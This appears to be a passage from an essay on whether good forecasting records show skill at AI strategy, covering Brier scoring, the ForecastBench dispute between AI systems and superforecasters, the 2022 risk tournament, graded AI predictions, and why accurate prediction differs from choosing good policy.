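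Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data, had predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single sign predict them often and are occasionally right.

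Imagine 100 forecasters shortly before a market crash. Twenty are bold callers, who predict a crash half the time whatever the evidence, so 10 of them predict this one. The other 80 are careful and predict a crash only 10% of the time when one is coming, so 8 of them predict it. About 56% of the 18 successful forecasters are bold callers with no insight, though bold callers make up only 20% of the pool. If both groups predict a second crash at the same rates, about 86% of those who were right both times will be bold callers.

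A correct bold prediction is evidence of skill if skilled people predict such events more often than reckless people do, which depends on whether the environment offers valid cues. Denrell's conclusion that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is therefore too strong. If the careful forecasters could foresee 60% of crashes, 48 of them would be right alongside the 10 bold callers, and a correct call would be good evidence of skill. A forecaster deserves credit for a correct early warning about a well-understood engineering fault, but perhaps not for correctly guessing the year of an unprecedented breakthrough.

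A complete record mostly solves the problem, because it includes the false alarms. If crashes come in 5% of years, someone who says 5% every year will average a Brier score of about 0.05 (lower is better). A bold caller who says 90% in half the years and 5% in the others will average about 0.41. Spectators rarely score the complete record. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that the media focus on extreme events, and that judging forecasts only on those occasions can discredit even the most skilful forecaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who know this have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody will check their forecast unless the event occurs. A strategist who warns every year of an AI disaster within 12 months has the same reason to exaggerate.

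### The dispute over ForecastBench

In 2026 forecasters disagreed about whether AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, and much of the disagreement was about what to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, which takes half of its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

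Good Judgment objected within days. The company has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, owns the trademark on "Superforecaster" and is building its own AI forecasting tools, but some of its objections are sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complained that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally work. The newer AI systems had answered entirely different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to adjust statistically for difficulty, and it acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

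"Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weak finding, because almost any two forecasters will be indistinguishable if they are compared on too few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of such claims, mentions a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. With σ at 0.2, it would take about 17,000 independent questions to show that a gap this small is real.

A forecaster's score can also fall because the scoring scale has changed. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that in April superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi's system by 75.6 to 76.6, although they had made no new forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous recalculation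 of the results, traced their 4.7-point drop to the index, which depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. The change lowered the AI systems' scores too, so it doesn't explain Cassi's lead. But anyone who compared only the superforecasters' April and August scores would have thought they were getting worse.

Metaculus has made the cleaner comparison by having humans and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Hatch insists that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and full teams of superforecasters might still beat the bots. But on ordinary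 short-range questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best individual people.

Dominus used a different baseline, the market price. Forecasters on ForecastBench could see a recent price for each market question, so they could have earned a respectable score by copying it. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 exercise that had resolved, the superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100. Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system looked clearly better than the market, and neither result remained significant after correcting for the 527 entrants tested. Of those entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due.

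The same baseline works for a human adviser. Anyone can now get a good Brier score without using any judgment, by copying market prices or paying a few dollars for an AI system's answers. To learn about the adviser's own skill, a funder would have to compare each forecast with the market price or AI forecast available on the day the adviser made it.

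## Whether accuracy on resolvable questions carries over to AI strategy

Suppose the funder makes that comparison over several hundred questions and her adviser beats the market price. She now has good evidence of the adviser's skill, and premise 2 of the argument is that this skill will carry over to AI strategy. In Hogarth's terms, the adviser learned in one setting and will work in another. Tournament questions mostly concern familiar kinds of events within a year or so, while much of AI strategy concerns unprecedented events over decades. The same people answered both kinds of question in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which remains the nearest thing to a direct test.

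### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the danger to humanity by 2100. It hoped to learn, among other things, whether short-run accuracy could show whose long-run estimates to trust.

On the 38 questions that have resolved, the superforecasters and the domain experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This partly supports premise 2, because superforecasters earn their title mainly on world politics but did about as well here as specialists on bioweapons, energy and AI.

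However, individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who habitually expects little change will score well on such questions. The same habit would lead them to put a low probability on an AI catastrophe, whether or not the true risk is low. AI strategists disagree largely about whether a break with the past is coming, and a record on questions where the past continued provides little evidence about that.

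On four questions about AI the past did not continue. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
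| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on the pace of AI progress, so they are not independent tests. Counted as a single test of typical strength, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1.

The climate questions make even that advantage harder to interpret. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.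 Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own fields. In that case, the AI experts' forecasts were better partly because their field happened to boom.

### What the missing correlation shows

The institute also sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter and the least accurate quarter gave similar typical estimates.

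This result is compatible with forecasting skill being useful on long-run questions. The institute had to correlate accuracy on resolvable questions with people's estimates of the risk, since nobody knows how accurate those estimates are. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 10%, two poor forecasters say 1% and 19%, and two good ones say 9% and 11%. The good forecasters are much closer to the right estimate, but both pairs average 10%, so the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk is zero.

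A noisy record could also hide a real relationship. Even if all 169 people had answered every question, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.15 to be significant. Suppose that the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of the risk was 0.3, and that only 30% of the variation in short-run scores came from lasting skill. The expected correlation between scores and estimates would then be 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16, and the tournament's result would not have been significant nearly half the time.

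A strong correlation wouldn't have proved that skill carries over, either. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly regardless of the evidence will do well on the benchmark questions and will probably also give a high estimate of the danger.

In this tournament, the most accurate forecasters did not cluster around one view of the risk. If they had, a legislator could have cited them in the dispute between Amodei, Lifland and Häggström.

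### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

The institute now runs a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its early results repeat the pattern of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in a round held in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the report pointed out that the test was small. GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, and the leading models before it had each solved one, so the progress expected to take five years amounted to solving a few more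 problems.

By spring 2026, superforecasters were no longer clearly more cautious than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both groups' forecasts of how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success, measured in hours of skilled human work. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3.4 hours among experts. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

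Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's importance more than experts had. On a ten-point scale, where electricity counts as an 8 and agriculture as a 9, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Good forecasters are supposed to revise their views like this, but anyone who followed the superforecasters' advice on AI in 2022 would have acted on the earlier estimates, and could not have told from their excellent records in world politics that those estimates were too low.

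AI seems to have been hard to forecast for some time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a 2023 analysis, reported an average score of 0.70 for the Metaculus community's AI forecasts, compared with 2.17 for all its forecasts of numerical quantities (higher is better). AI questions may simply be harder, so the gap doesn't show that the forecasters were less skilled at them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly, a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, though he adds that some experts see no problem. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. According to Todd, it did so in September. One such surprise proves little, because a good forecaster's 5% events happen 5% of the time, but the forecasters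 keep missing in the same direction, and that does count against them.

Alexander also describes a more direct test of whether skill carries over, though the forecasters were AI systems. In about late 2025, the institute gave them conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. People could have the same weakness, but the systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was, and superforecasters are less likely to have that problem.

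The pace of progress does affect the risk, so errors about the pace are also errors about strategy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. If a senator accepts both figures, ignores the cases in between, and raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her estimate of the risk rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. A good record on AI progress can therefore change a risk estimate, but it doesn't resolve the larger disagreement about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything so deadly could happen. Some panelists expected that they would and others did not, and accurate forecasts of benchmark scores are no evidence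 about which group is right.

The survey of 2025 forecasts run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, shows the same limit. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on its 421 participants, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half did about as well on questions about AI benchmarks as those who expected this later. The later group scored slightly better, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time if there were no real difference. Epoch AI points out that someone who doubts that benchmarks measure much can expect rapid gains on them and still think that human-level AI is decades away. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, disagree in this way. If they would forecast the same scores, no number of benchmark questions can show which of them is right about the decades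 ahead.

Questions closer to strategy are harder to score fairly. LEAP asked when a major government would first restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The ban did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had predicted almost exactly what happened would have received no credit.

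LEAP sometimes uses the panel's own opinion to resolve a question that no event can settle. Its question about artificial general intelligence resolves when more than half the panelists agree that such AI exists. For another question, panelists predict what share of the panel will choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of the world in 2030. Critics discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and the institute corrected its wording. A high score on questions like these would partly reflect skill at predicting other panelists' opinions.

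### Thomas Larsen's case against deferring to superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, argues that hearing superforecasters' opinions on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind ("basically no update"). He accepts four reasons for deferring to someone: they have a good record in the exact field in question, their field selects strongly for correct beliefs, they keep making arguments that one can see are right, or they are honest and much smarter than oneself. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI.

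Larsen insists on a track record in the specific field because people with sound views about their own subject often have wild views about others. He cites superforecasters' repeated underestimates of AI performance on benchmarks. He anticipates the objection that benchmarks aren't real-world effects, but doubts that superforecasters would have predicted revenue any better, though he knew of no systematic forecasts. LEAP has since provided one that supports him. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July.

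A critic replied that this standard disqualifies everybody. AI's effects on the world depend on the technology, on regulation, and on how fast people and companies adopt it, and nobody has a verified record of predicting all three together. Even an engineer who predicted every benchmark correctly hasn't shown that they can predict what Congress will do. Specialists therefore deserve less confidence than they often get, but this is no reason to trust superforecasters more. The critic would start from the superforecasters' view and move some way towards the views of people like Larsen, who have been right more often about AI, and asked for someone to work out how far.

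Larsen compares how superforecasters and mathematicians are selected. Other mathematicians can check a proof, so someone who keeps making mistakes won't last in the profession. Selection for forecasting is much weaker. Another participant in the discussion guessed that 30% to 60% of people working full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time. If that is even roughly right, an adviser who isn't a superforecaster may never have tried to become one. The critic answered that theories about AI risk are equally hard to check, which weakens Larsen's own view too, and that several fairly independent opinions are probably better than one expert's.

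Larsen found the superforecasters he talked to intelligent and reasonable but not very knowledgeable about AI. Their main argument was that new technologies rarely cause extinction. He thinks AI is more like the arrival of a smarter species, so the safety record of past technologies is the wrong comparison. A former Metaculus employee reported much the same experience and said many forecasters were barely aware of the arguments for AI risk and not curious about them.

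The critic called this reasoning partly circular because Larsen uses his own view of AI to decide which arguments are good, then dismisses the people who don't share that view. Larsen agreed that he was relying on his own judgment but denied that this was a fault, since being convinced by someone's arguments is an ordinary reason to trust them. That defence works for Larsen, who has studied the subject, but it doesn't help the senator. She would need to know whether AI is more like a species or a technology before she could tell which adviser was arguing well, and if she knew that, she would have little need for an adviser. Much of the dispute depends on which comparison is right, and no tournament has scored anyone on that question.

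Finally, Larsen argues that becoming a superforecaster selects for general intelligence no more strongly than getting a perfect score on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and he wouldn't defer to someone on AI because of their SAT score.

He also observes that the people he recognised at the top of the 2025 AI survey were all specialists in AI risk, though he admits that the people he recognises are a biased sample. The pool of participants was biased too, because the organisers recruited mainly through their own newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. If few generalist forecasters entered, AI-risk specialists would have filled the top places even without being any better. The list also doesn't divide neatly into specialists and forecasters, since Peter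 Wildeford, who came 14th, regularly places near the top of forecasting contests.

Larsen has shown that superforecasters had a bias about the speed of AI progress, but people can correct for a known bias without discarding the superforecasters' opinions. His argument is also stronger against the superforecasters of 2022 than against those of 2026. In LEAP's survey on risks, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert.

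One participant thought that how far forecasting skill carries over depends mostly on how specialised and complicated a question is, and less on how short its time horizon is. Superforecasters do well on geopolitics, but a chess player is a better person to ask about a chess move, even though the result of the game will be known within hours. An experienced grantmaker would probably predict the results of a grant better than a superforecaster. He found it very unclear where long-term questions about AI belong on this spectrum.

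### Yudkowsky's record

A record of predictions about AI itself ought to be a more useful guide than skill earned elsewhere. Yudkowsky has been making such predictions for longer than almost anyone, and Garfinkel's case against deferring to him goes beyond the two early failures described above. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and using little computing power to write an AI that could then reprogram itself. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had important gaps, so he was far too confident when he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%.

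Readers objected to the choice of examples. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and he has publicly disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel thinks it still counts, because Yudkowsky was nearly certain then, as he is now, that a new technology would soon kill everyone. But a list of failures chosen by a critic can't show how often someone is wrong. Another commentator complained that people refuse to credit Yudkowsky's successes without Metaculus-style scores, yet accept an unscored list of his failures. The complaint is fair, and a policy maker who counts the failures should also count the successes, while giving both less weight than a scored record.

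The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people with no embarrassing failures have never made a large claim. Ngo added that Garfinkel's method favours people who report a cautious blend of everyone's opinions over people who say what their own reasoning implies. If everyone defers to the cautious people, they are deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others, much as the scientists in Huang's simulation did.

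Garfinkel answered that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. Ngo largely accepted this, but thought the probabilities seldom matter for decisions. He imagined an organisation that is valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's central claims are true. Yudkowsky might put 90% on those claims and Ngo 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and then give it 30% of the weight, which makes the probability 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%. Ignoring Yudkowsky would leave it at 10%. Ngo thinks that in a field this uncertain, a factor of two should rarely change a grant decision.

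Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the probabilities can matter enormously. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone believes that preventing a deadly pandemic would help in only one future in 10,000, while someone who puts the chance below 50% believes it would help in more than half of them. A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention therefore needs to know which estimate is closer to right.

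Both are right about their own examples. A strategist has to notice what matters and also weigh it, but a forecasting record measures only the weighing, because someone else chose the questions. A person's record, good or bad, therefore doesn't show whether they have ideas worth hearing. Ngo's evidence for Yudkowsky's talent is that many people concerned about AI risk have moved towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade. This is a form of peer approval and has the usual weaknesses.

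### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Around the end of 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find predictions they disagreed on, so that the outcomes could be evidence for one view over the other. They found this surprisingly difficult. Yudkowsky expected life to go on mostly as usual until AI abruptly transformed the world, while Christiano expected growth to keep accelerating smoothly, but both forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything measurable. Yudkowsky replied that he had little interest in many of the quantities Christiano cared about, such as investment in a particular company.

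Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at roughly 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer.

At 8% and 16%, the outcome favours Yudkowsky by only 2 to 1. An observer who had been undecided about which of them understood AI progress better should now be about 67% confident that it was Yudkowsky. The senator who started at 30% for her second adviser would rise to about 46% on evidence of this strength, and she should still follow the first. Neither man had expected the medal. Their Brier scores on the question were about 0.71 and 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50%. (The same result favours Yudkowsky over the superforecasters of 2022 by about 7 to 1, although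 they gave their answers several months later.)

Observers would have learned more from a larger set of bets. But if two theories predict the same events until shortly before AI transforms the world, no record from the earlier years can show which is right. Christiano counted this against Yudkowsky, because Christiano's own view made claims about the near future that could prove wrong. That is a good reason to prefer theories that can be tested early, but it doesn't show that a theory which can't be tested early is false.

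### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with many dated numerical predictions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had progressed on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario fitted into a year would take about 18 months.

Some of the predictions were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, when the scenario had $18 billion. Others weren't, including a predicted score of 85% by mid-2025 on a test of software repairs, where the best model managed 74.5%. The overall figure also depends on choices that the authors had to make:

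- Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would give a pace of 75%. The authors preferred to average over categories, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power.
- The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace on their published graph, but at 104% of the pace their model actually implied. The graph contained an error.
- Their grade for how much AI speeds up AI research rests on their own estimates, and they had meanwhile lowered the estimate for early 2025.

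The authors published their workings, so outsiders can dispute these choices. By October 2026, Todd put the pace at 70% to 90% and counted AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts available. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September, compared with the scenario's forecast of $38 billion for the largest company.

None of this yields a Brier score, because a scenario describes one course of events without assigning probabilities to its steps. Todd notes that the authors meant the scenario as the single most likely course, which came earlier than their median forecast. Still, a policy maker can reasonably conclude that the authors understood the direction and rough speed of AI progress better than most people.

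The authors' most important error for strategy may have been in a number they did not grade for pace. The scenario had the leading American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and the authors now estimate a lead of 0 to 2 months. With a one-month lead, a company could not observe a wait like Amodei's alone and stay ahead, as it could with a nine-month lead. So people can be right about how fast AI is improving and still be wrong about a fact that the choice of policy depends on. The scenario's most important claims, about AI automating research and escaping human control, concern a period that had not begun when the authors graded themselves.

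### How much a record should raise expectations

A formula makes it possible to calculate what premise 2 would have to deliver. It has three inputs:

- *z* is how far a person's record stands above the average forecaster's, in standard deviations.
- *Reliability* is the share of the variation in records that comes from lasting skill. It equals the correlation that two equally informative records of the same people would have with each other.
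- *ρ* is the correlation between forecasting skill and strategic skill.

Then:

expected strategic skill = ρ · √reliability · z

The correlation between a person's record and the skill behind it is the square root of the record's reliability, and the correlation between that skill and strategic skill is ρ. If the luck in the record is unrelated to strategic skill, the correlation between the record and strategic skill is the product of these two. If everything also follows a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), multiplying this product by the record's z-score, z, gives the person's expected strategic skill, in standard deviations above the average for the same group of people.

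If someone's record on resolvable questions is 2 standard deviations above average, the record's reliability is 0.64, and skill on those questions correlates with strategic skill at ρ = 0.3, then their expected strategic skill is 0.3 × √0.64 × 2 = 0.48 standard deviations above average. Strategic skill still varies among people with the same record, with a standard deviation of about 0.97, so this person has about a 69% chance of being an above-average strategist and about a 64% chance of being a better strategist than someone with an average record.

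These results depend heavily on ρ. With the same record and reliability:

| ρ | Expected strategic skill | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 1.12 | 91% |

A longer record would help only to a limited extent. If the forecaster answered so many questions that luck no longer affected the record, reliability would rise to 1. With ρ at 0.3 and the record still 2 standard deviations above average, expected strategic skill would then rise only to 0.60 standard deviations above average, and the chance of being above average to 74%. More questions of the same kind could not raise either figure further.

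Nobody can estimate the correlation ρ directly, because that requires both a forecasting score and a strategy score for each person. Tournaments supply the forecasting scores. A strategy score would require knowing how well each person's strategic choices turned out compared with the alternatives, and those outcomes are missing for the reasons given earlier.

Researchers can measure how forecasting skill correlates with things that resemble strategic skill. When the next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, the institute will be able to check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. But a correlation with a substitute puts only loose limits on the correlation with strategic skill itself. Suppose forecasting skill correlated at 0.6 with accuracy on long-range AI questions, and this accuracy correlated at 0.5 with strategic skill. If forecasting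 skill and strategic skill had no other connection, the correlation between them, ρ, would be the product of the two figures, 0.3. Without that assumption, ρ could be anything from about −0.39 to 0.99.

ρ is probably positive for strategy as a whole, since clear reasoning and a willingness to change one's mind should help with both forecasting and strategy. It probably also varies among the judgments that make up a strategy. It may be quite high for predicting what next year's models can do, because that task closely resembles the questions on which forecasters earn their records. For judging whether a 60-day wait makes a catastrophe less likely, any value of ρ one puts into the formula is itself an intuition about AI strategy.

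## Why predicting well is not the same as choosing well

Even if the forecasters with the best records are also the best at predicting how AI will develop and how governments will respond, a senator who follows their advice is still relying on premise 3, that predictive skill is what strategic choice needs. Her vote on a law can help bring it about or prevent it, whereas forecasters are scored mostly on events they do not influence.

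### What a strategist does besides forecasting

A lot has to go right before Amodei's wait makes anyone safer. Somebody has to notice that the use of AI to improve AI is worth legislating on, among the hundreds of other issues a senator could spend time on. Somebody has to think of the options, including ones that no campaigner has proposed. The senator has to decide how many months she would delay new medicines in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe, and estimate what the law would change. Then her allies have to get the bill through committee, and the new agency has to hire people who can tell a large upgrade from a small one.

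Two legislators could agree on every forecast and still vote differently. They might both expect waiting to lower the risk by one percentage point and delay some cures by three months, but weigh those effects differently. Someone who predicts events perfectly may also be bad at carrying out a plan. In November 2023, an outsider might have predicted that OpenAI's directors would fail to keep Sam Altman out, without knowing how they could have succeeded.

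People disagree about how much of good judgment a forecasting record captures. Linch (2020) put the question to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?* One reader guessed that forecasting was about 1% of good judgment and listed almost 40 aspects of it. Linch replied that good forecasters also need many of these, such as knowing whom to trust and when an analogy holds. Without those, the list still includes setting an agenda, designing solutions and building consensus. Linch eventually divided good judgment into forming good enough models of the world and making good decisions with them. Forecasting bears directly only on the models, and even there it doesn't test whether someone asks the right questions, since a person could have an excellent Brier score on a subject that doesn't matter.

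80,000 Hours' *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it* links predicting well and choosing well more closely, partly because of how it defines judgement. It defines judgement as the ability to "weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions", and treats strategy and decision making as separate skills. It accepts that forecasting leaves out the choice of questions, but expects that people who get better at forecasting will probably get better at judgement too. That may well be true of judgement in this narrow sense, but the senator needs the wider sense because she is looking for someone who can choose. The post adds that a good strategy can make judgement less necessary, for instance by including a backup plan in case the judgement is wrong.

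### Whether choosing reduces to predicting

One could defend premise 3 more boldly by claiming that everything a strategist does, apart from weighing values, is prediction. If the best action is the one with the best consequences, choosing means predicting the consequences of each option and comparing them. Picking the right question means predicting which inquiry will be useful, and making a backup plan means predicting what might fail. On this view, anyone with sound values who chooses badly must be predicting something badly.

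Inventing options is the hardest case for this view. Suppose the senator has an oracle that gives the correct probability for any question she asks. She asks how likely a catastrophe is with a 60-day wait, a 90-day wait and no wait, and gets the right answer for each, but she learns nothing about a rule she hasn't thought of, such as a cap on the computing power that companies may use for automated AI research.

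She could not ask about every possible bill. A bill with 20 clauses and four ways to word each one has 4²⁰ versions, or about 1.1 trillion, and at one question a second she would need almost 35,000 years. Somebody has to pick out the few versions worth asking about. Picking them may itself be a prediction about where the good ideas are, but no tournament scores it, because the organisers write the questions.

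Thinking of a better option can also matter more than ranking options accurately. Suppose one adviser ranks options perfectly but can think of only two, which lower the risk by 1 and 2 percentage points. A second adviser also thinks of an option that lowers it by 6, but has only an even chance of recognising it as the best. The first adviser's choice lowers the risk by 2 points, while the second's lowers it by at least 3 on average, provided none of the options raises the risk.

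The defence works better for estimating the effects of an action. The question "What will happen if we pass this law, and what will happen if we don't?" calls for two predictions, but only one can ever be scored, because we will either pass the law or not.

### Two strategists with the same score

Two strategists both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days passes. Without the law, the first says 30%, because safety researchers would have less time to study each new model. The second says 10%, because she thinks the wait would let less careful companies abroad catch up. So they disagree about whether the law would lower or raise the risk by 10 points, even though they make the same forecast for what happens if it passes.

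Suppose two strategists both forecast a 20% chance of catastrophe if Congress passes a law. Without the law, one forecasts 30% and the other 10%, so the first thinks the law reduces the risk and the second thinks it increases it. If Congress passes the law, both get the same Brier score, which is 0.64 if a catastrophe follows and 0.04 if none does. Nobody can score the 30% or the 10%, because those forecasts describe a world without the law.

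Asking them for a single overall forecast before the vote wouldn't have helped much. If both had given the bill an even chance, they would have put the risk at 25% and 15%. If the true risk under the law is 20%, each forecast is off by 5 points, so their expected scores are equal too, at 0.1625.

An action's effect is the difference between two probabilities, one with the action and one without it. Even if everyone knew that the risk under the law was exactly 20%, the risk without it could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the law might have added as much as 20 points or removed as much as 80. A record of predicting what happened therefore doesn't by itself show even whether an action raised or lowered the risk. If the strategists gave the same excellent answers to a thousand more questions about life under the law, the senator might reasonably trust both of them over a stranger, but she would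 still have no way to choose between them.

A forecaster could even be perfect on conditional questions and still mislead her. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, distinguish the chance of an outcome given that something happens from its chance given that somebody makes it happen. The two differ if the same cause lies behind both events. Congress might be more likely to pass the wait after a frightening incident, and such incidents might be commoner in futures that are dangerous anyway. Here is an invented example:

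| | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening incident (half of futures) | 90% | 30% | 40% |
| No incident (the other half) | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The law lowers the risk in both rows. But it passes mostly in futures where an incident has occurred, so a perfect forecaster would put the risk at 27.5% if the law passes and 13% if it doesn't. A senator who mistook that gap for the law's effect would vote against a law that helps.

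### When one can estimate the missing outcome

Medical researchers have the same difficulty, since no patient can both take a drug and not take it. They deal with this by comparing a group that takes the drug with a group that doesn't. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) taught a class on "the elusive control groups in policy debates". In AI strategy, control groups are much easier to find for small actions than for large ones.

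A funder who makes many similar decisions can create a control group by awarding some grants by lottery. To have an 80% chance of detecting that funding raises the success rate from p₁ to p₂, she needs roughly this many proposals in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If money raises the rate from 50% to 80%, she needs about 36 funded and 36 unfunded proposals, which a large funder could manage. If it raises the rate only to 60%, she needs about 385 of each. For a law that cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 separate worlds with the law and 2,300 without it, each observed for a year.

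An AI company could also test the effects of the wait by letting a random half of its research teams use a new model at once and making the others wait 60 days. The company would learn something about how much the wait slows research, but not whether the slower research was safer.

Natural experiments, in which an accident or a rule treats similar cases differently, are scarcer. Outsiders can compare Anthropic under its 14-day wait with rivals that have no wait, but Anthropic chose the wait and differs from its rivals in other ways. Comparing states with different AI laws is also difficult because the same few companies operate in all of them.

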